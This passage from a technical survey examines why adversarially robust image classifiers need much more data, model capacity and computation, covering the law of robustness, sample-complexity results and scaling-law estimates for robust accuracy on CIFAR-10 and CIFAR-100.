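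An attacker can still do damage by forcing the classifier to abstain, as Shafahi and colleagues note. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove for two-class problems that, however one chooses the inputs on which to abstain, improving robustness worsens performance on unaltered inputs. They found the same trade-off in tests on all ten MNIST digits.

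## How much data and how large a model does smoothness require?

In the worst case, the number of training examples needed to learn a smooth and accurate classifier grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Image classification requires less data than that, but still a lot. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set adds only about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy. Model size matters most when a network memorizes noisy labels, because memorizing them smoothly can take thousands of times as many parameters as memorizing them without that constraint.

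### Covering the space

A training set gives correct labels only at isolated points, and a smooth score extends each label to nearby inputs. If we assume nothing else about the data, every input needs a training point close by. Suppose every point in a ten-dimensional unit cube must have a training point within 0.1 of it in every coordinate. Each training point covers a cube of side 0.2 and volume 0.2¹⁰, so we need at least 5¹⁰ training points, or nearly 10 million. In 3,072 dimensions the minimum is about 10²¹⁴⁷.

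Randomly drawn examples leave gaps, so more are needed. Prach and Lampert work out how many nearest-neighbour classification needs in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Suppose inputs of different classes are always at least 0.2 apart in l-infinity distance. A test input with a training example within 0.1 then keeps its correct label under any change smaller than 0.05. If the cube is divided into cells of side 0.1, two points in the same cell are at most 0.1 apart. With K cells and n random examples, the expected share of test inputs whose cell contains no example is at most K/(2.718 × n). An average of 37 examples per cell, or 370 billion examples in ten dimensions, keeps this share below 1%.

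Only cells where data occur count towards K. If the data lay on a flat two-dimensional sheet parallel to two of the cube's axes, they would occupy 100 cells, and 3,700 examples would be enough. The number of directions in which the data vary therefore matters far more than the number of pixels. But covering doesn't explain how networks learn from 50,000 photographs. Even if the images of a class vary in only 10 main directions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated, covering them would still take hundreds of billions of examples, so the networks must use some regularity besides closeness.

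### How smoothness changes the rate

One such regularity is smoothness in the true relation between inputs and labels. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. To estimate it, divide the space into cells of side h and average the labels in each cell. If η meets a Hölder condition with exponent β, the width of the cell causes an error of about h^β. A cell contains about n × h^d examples, where d is the dimension, so chance adds an error of about 1/√(n × h^d). Small cells reduce the first error and increase the second. At the best compromise, the total error is of order

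n^(−β/(2β + d)).

The same formula holds for smoothness of order above 1 if we fit a polynomial in each cell instead of taking an average. Halving the error then takes 2^(2 + d/β) times as much data:

| Smoothness β | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 4.2 million | 6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 1 | 16 | 4,096 | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 5.3 | 16 | 4.2 million |

The amount of data needed depends on the dimension d and the smoothness β only through the ratio d/β, so making β ten times as large offsets having ten times as many dimensions. If each coordinate has its own order βⱼ, as in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, the sum of 1/βⱼ over all coordinates replaces d/β. A coordinate along which η hardly varies can have a very large βⱼ and add almost nothing to the sum, so the amount of data needed depends almost entirely on the coordinates that matter for the label.

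The paper's main result compares the error rate under attack with the lowest error rate any classifier could have without an attack. The excess has two parts. One shrinks as the training set grows, at the rate above or faster, depending on how rarely η is close to 1/2. The other depends on the attack radius r, and more data does not reduce it. This second part is of order r when η is fairly smooth and larger when η is rougher. It depends on η's smoothness only along the roughest coordinate. With β = 1/2 and a typical share of doubtful inputs, it is of order r^(2/3), so an attack of radius 0.001 adds about 0.01 to the error rate.

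The proof also shows why a robust classifier should ignore fine detail. Suppose η rises slightly above 1/2 in a strip of width h, by about h^β. If the classifier ignores the strip, it gives a share h of the inputs the less likely label, which raises the total error by about h^(β+1). Giving the strip its own label exposes every input within r of its edges to attack, which adds about r to the error under attack. Ignoring the strip is better when h is below r^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and r = 0.01, that covers strips up to 0.1 wide, ten times the attack radius.

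These rates assume that inputs occur throughout the cube with a density that never gets close to zero. Natural images badly violate that assumption, so the formulas help explain why learning needs so much data but can't predict how many photographs a network needs.

### The law of robustness

Smoothness can also require a large model. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "universal law of robustness" for functions that fit noisy labels very closely. If a function with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions to below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order

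ε × √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ε measures how far below the noise level the fit goes.

For example, suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and a random 10% of them are wrong. Without knowing which labels are wrong, the best prediction is 0.8 or −0.8. Its average squared error, 0.36, is the noise level. A function with an average squared error of 0.06 on the training set must have memorized some of the wrong labels, and its ε is 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.3.

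The law rests on these assumptions:

- The labels are noisy. Without noise, a function with a small Lipschitz constant might fit any number of examples.
- The parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the function only a little.
- The examples are independent.
- The inputs have a typical length of about 1 and satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that, as on a high-dimensional sphere, every function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs.

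The assumption about noise is realistic. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled.

The proof compares how hard it is for one function to match the noise with how many functions the model offers:

1. A function that fits the labels to below the noise level must correlate with the noise. Expanding the squared error shows that the average of noise times score must be at least about ε/2.
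2. For one function chosen before seeing the data, this is extremely unlikely. By isoperimetry its scores vary by only about L/√d, and multiplying them by n independent noise values and averaging gives about L/√(nd). The chance of reaching ε/2 is at most exp(−constant × ε²nd/L²).
3. A fine grid over the p parameters represents all the model's functions, to a good approximation, by about exp(p × a logarithm) of them.
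4. Some function in the grid can match the noise only if their number makes up for the small chance of each one. So p must be at least of order ε²nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

With one parameter per example (p = n), the bound on L is ε × √d, or about 55 × ε for CIFAR-10. Keeping L constant requires on the order of nd parameters, which is d times as many.

### What the law implies for CIFAR-10

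CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Roughly this many numbers are also enough when the inputs are spread out, because the distance-based score g stores only the training set, which is nd numbers. It can give random points in high dimensions any labels without becoming steep, since the points are so far apart.

The law leaves out constants, so 154 million parameters should not be treated as a threshold. With ε = 0.3, L = 1 and 10% wrong labels, the chance in the second step is about exp(−4.8 million). If each parameter has 16 bits, it can take 65,536 values and multiplies the number of functions by about e¹¹. The argument then requires some 430,000 parameters, or 43 million for a score that is ten times flatter. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a fully rigorous version with explicit but unoptimized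 constants. This version is much weaker still, since its bound on L exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than ten parameters.

The right value of d is also uncertain. Von Berg and colleagues note that if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, the dimension of the surface can replace the number of pixels. If the surface has 20 dimensions, nd falls to a million.

The law gives a model size that is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient, and the architecture and training determine whether a large enough model achieves one. Peter describes a 2023 study of two kinds of simplified network. A network with random, fixed inner weights stayed fragile at every size, while certain networks in the neural tangent kernel setting came close to the law's bound once p was of order nd.

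A model can also avoid the law's limit on smoothness by not memorizing the noise. A kernel classifier with a strong enough penalty, for example, does not fit wrong labels.

### Weaker assumptions

The law grew out of a conjecture about two-layer networks with weights of any size. According to Peter, a preprint from July 2026 proves that conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for all piecewise linear activation functions, such as the ReLU. Peter's own paper relaxes four of the general law's assumptions. Among other things, it allows the model to output several scores, and it allows examples from a Markov chain, where each input depends on the previous one, without changing the rate. It also allows inputs that concentrate less sharply than isoperimetry requires, provided the model isn't too large for its training set.

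The fourth extension covers data from several sources. Isoperimetry has a constant c, which is larger when functions on the data vary more, and the bound on L is proportional to 1/√c. If 90% of the data have c = 1 and 10% have c = 11, the earlier argument works only with c = 11 for all the data. Peter shows that the average, c = 2, is enough, which makes the bound 2.3 times stronger.

Wu and colleagues drop the isoperimetry assumption and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. They prove that L is at least of order ε√(n/p). The factor √d disappears because a function on arbitrary data may vary by up to about L instead of L/√d. They take this to mean that one parameter per example may be enough for a smooth fit. That may be true for some data, but a weaker lower bound that covers every distribution doesn't show that one parameter per example is enough for any particular distribution.

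Their other bound holds for every function, whatever its number of parameters:

L is at least of order ε × n^(1/d).

The covering argument also works in reverse. When n points fill a ball in d dimensions, the nearest ones are about n^(−1/d) apart. Noisy labels at neighbouring points often disagree, so a function that reproduces them must have a steepness that scales as n^(1/d). In ten dimensions with 10 million examples, n^(1/d) is about 5. For CIFAR-10 it is 1.004, and doubling it would take about 2³⁰⁷² times as many images, so this bound is irrelevant to photographs unless their true dimension is very low.

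Wu and colleagues conclude that very large training sets hurt robustness, and suggest shrinking them or adding extra coordinates to spread the data out. This advice seems mistaken if the goal is a good classifier. More data make it harder to memorize noise smoothly, but they also make memorizing unnecessary, because averaging many nearby labels cancels the noise.

### A law for labels

The original law concerns scores. In March 2026, von Berg and colleagues proved a counterpart for labels that uses class stability (the average distance to the decision boundary) instead of the Lipschitz constant.

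They consider a finite collection of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of their number. This includes any network whose weights have a fixed number of bits. Suppose that even the best classifier in the collection mislabels at least a share ε of new inputs, and that some classifier's error rate on the training set is at least ε below that of the best one on new inputs. If p is at least n and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the class stability of that classifier is at most of order

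(1/ε) × √(p/(nd)),

apart from a small term of order 1/√d. At p = n, this is about 0.018/ε for 3,072 dimensions, in units where a typical input has length 1. To keep the average distance from shrinking as the dimension grows, p has to be of order nd, as in the original law.

The result needs two mild conditions, that the input space is connected and that one class's region includes its boundary. Without them, the proof gives a weaker bound that requires p of order n√d, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger class stability, which rose along with test accuracy. This agrees with the law but doesn't show that its mechanism is the cause, since extra width also changes other aspects of training.

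### Why robust learning takes more examples

The need for more data is separate from the need for more parameters, and it exists even when all the labels are correct. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described a simple problem in which one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs on the order of √d examples, where d is the input dimension.

Suppose each of 10,000 coordinates averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 5, and a linear score uses the coordinates of a single example from the first class as its weights. A new input from that class then has an average score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.5 can therefore lower the score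 by more than 20,000 and flip almost every prediction.

Averaging ten training examples cancels much of the noise. The average score is still 10,000, but the absolute weights add up to about 15,000, so the attacker can lower the score by about 7,500. About 99.5% of inputs keep their labels under attack. Resisting the attack takes more examples than ordinary classification because the attacker can exploit the noise in every weight, while in ordinary classification the noise in different weights mostly cancels.

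A factor of √d is modest, about 55 for CIFAR-10. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argue that the main obstacle is often computation rather than data. If a list of N classifiers contains a robust one, we can test every classifier on the list against attacks on the training examples and keep the best. This needs a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of N. Even for a list of 2³⁰⁷² classifiers, that logarithm is only about 2,100, but nobody can test that many classifiers.

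Bubeck and colleagues then construct a task for which they prove that no algorithm in a broad family can find a robust classifier efficiently. A simple linear classifier solves the task when there are no attacks, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find a robust one. But the robust signal lies in a random low-dimensional subspace, where the data look almost exactly like Gaussian noise. An algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many averages to find that signal. Gradient descent, logistic regression and support vector machines all learn this way. Nearest-neighbour classification doesn't, and they could not prove that it fails, though they expect it to.

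### A problem that needs exponentially many examples

Prach and Lampert construct a different task, in which the obstacle is the amount of data. Each input's first d − 1 coordinates are randomly 1 or −1, and a fixed table of random labels assigns one to each of their 2^(d−1) combinations. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign also reveals the label.

A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right, but an attacker can defeat it by setting that coordinate to zero. A classifier that looks up labels in the table is also always right, and it withstands any change of length less than 1. But learning the table requires seeing its entries. With 23 dimensions, the table has about 4.2 million entries, and a training set of 50,000 examples contains at most 1.2% of them. Any learning rule can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51%.

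This doesn't contradict Bubeck and colleagues, because there are 2^(2^(d−1)) possible tables, so even the logarithm of their number grows exponentially with d. Which result better describes photographs depends on how complicated the robust rule is. If a network of reasonable size could generate realistic images of each class, the list of candidate rules is short enough for a moderate training set. No realistic amount of data would be enough if recognizing a cat robustly were like looking it up in a random table. Human vision makes that extreme case hard to believe, but a milder version may well be true.

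Prach and Lampert found evidence for the milder version in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. The first 16 account for 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network that used only these classified about 43% of test images correctly. The components after the 512th account for only about 2% of the variance, yet a network that used only those reached about 85%. Small changes to an image can erase the information in these components, so a robust classifier can't rely on them. With only the first 16 components and those after the 512th, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified robust accuracy was 35%.

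They also trained Lipschitz networks on parts of the training set, adjusting the number of passes to keep the total computation the same. Doubling the number of images raised certified robust accuracy at radius 0.141 by about five points. More computation on the same images helped much less. Over a wider range the curve is S-shaped, flat at very small sizes and again near 100% accuracy, so the gain of five points per doubling doesn't continue indefinitely.

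Network size did not limit these results. One of the Lipschitz networks had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images even at radius 1, but did much worse on the test images. In the same work, a single architecture reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. This design can therefore fit the training data robustly or generalize, but so far it has not done both at once. BRONet and LipNeXt reached higher certified accuracy with extra generated images, which also suggests that size was not the limit.

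### The price of the remaining gap

Adversarial training has a measured cost curve. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They fitted the loss with

A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, partly because the attack at each step makes it nine times as expensive as ordinary training.

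With good generated images, the most compute-efficient way to improve robustness is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Earlier work had used networks too large for their data. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy against l-infinity changes of 8 grey levels, compared with 70.69% for the previous best, which had 267 million. With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, which Brau and colleagues round to 74% and give as the best measured result.

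Their formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors current in 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so reaching the predicted level would take roughly a billion times as much computation, with each tenfold increase adding less than two percentage points on average.

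The prediction extrapolates far beyond the data used for the fit, since the largest runs used only about 10²⁰ operations. A separate check supports the ceiling, though. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. They judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class, and that some clearly showed a different one, like the altered digits in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments. Excluding those 727 images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%. Part of the apparent gap is therefore due to a fault in the test, but the exact ceiling is uncertain because the check used only three people, all involved in the research.

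Later results fit the prediction of slow progress. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), which compares robust and ordinary networks, finds that progress has been much slower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The top CIFAR-100 entry on the public RobustBench leaderboard is still a network from 2023, with a robust accuracy of 42.66%. The runner-up scored 44.78% in the standard test but only 42.25% under a better-suited attack, so a lead of one or two points can easily vanish. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks falls only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. This is weaker evidence about adversarial examples, because most of the perturbations it tested were not worst-case.

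The estimate of 10³⁰ operations applies to one family of networks and one way of training them, and a better method could make it obsolete. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 for a network trained without adversarial examples. The network makes random choices while classifying, so the attack had to average over 20 runs at each step, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those for ordinary networks. If the CIFAR-100 result holds up against stronger attacks, it would be a far larger advance than any on the leaderboard since 2023.
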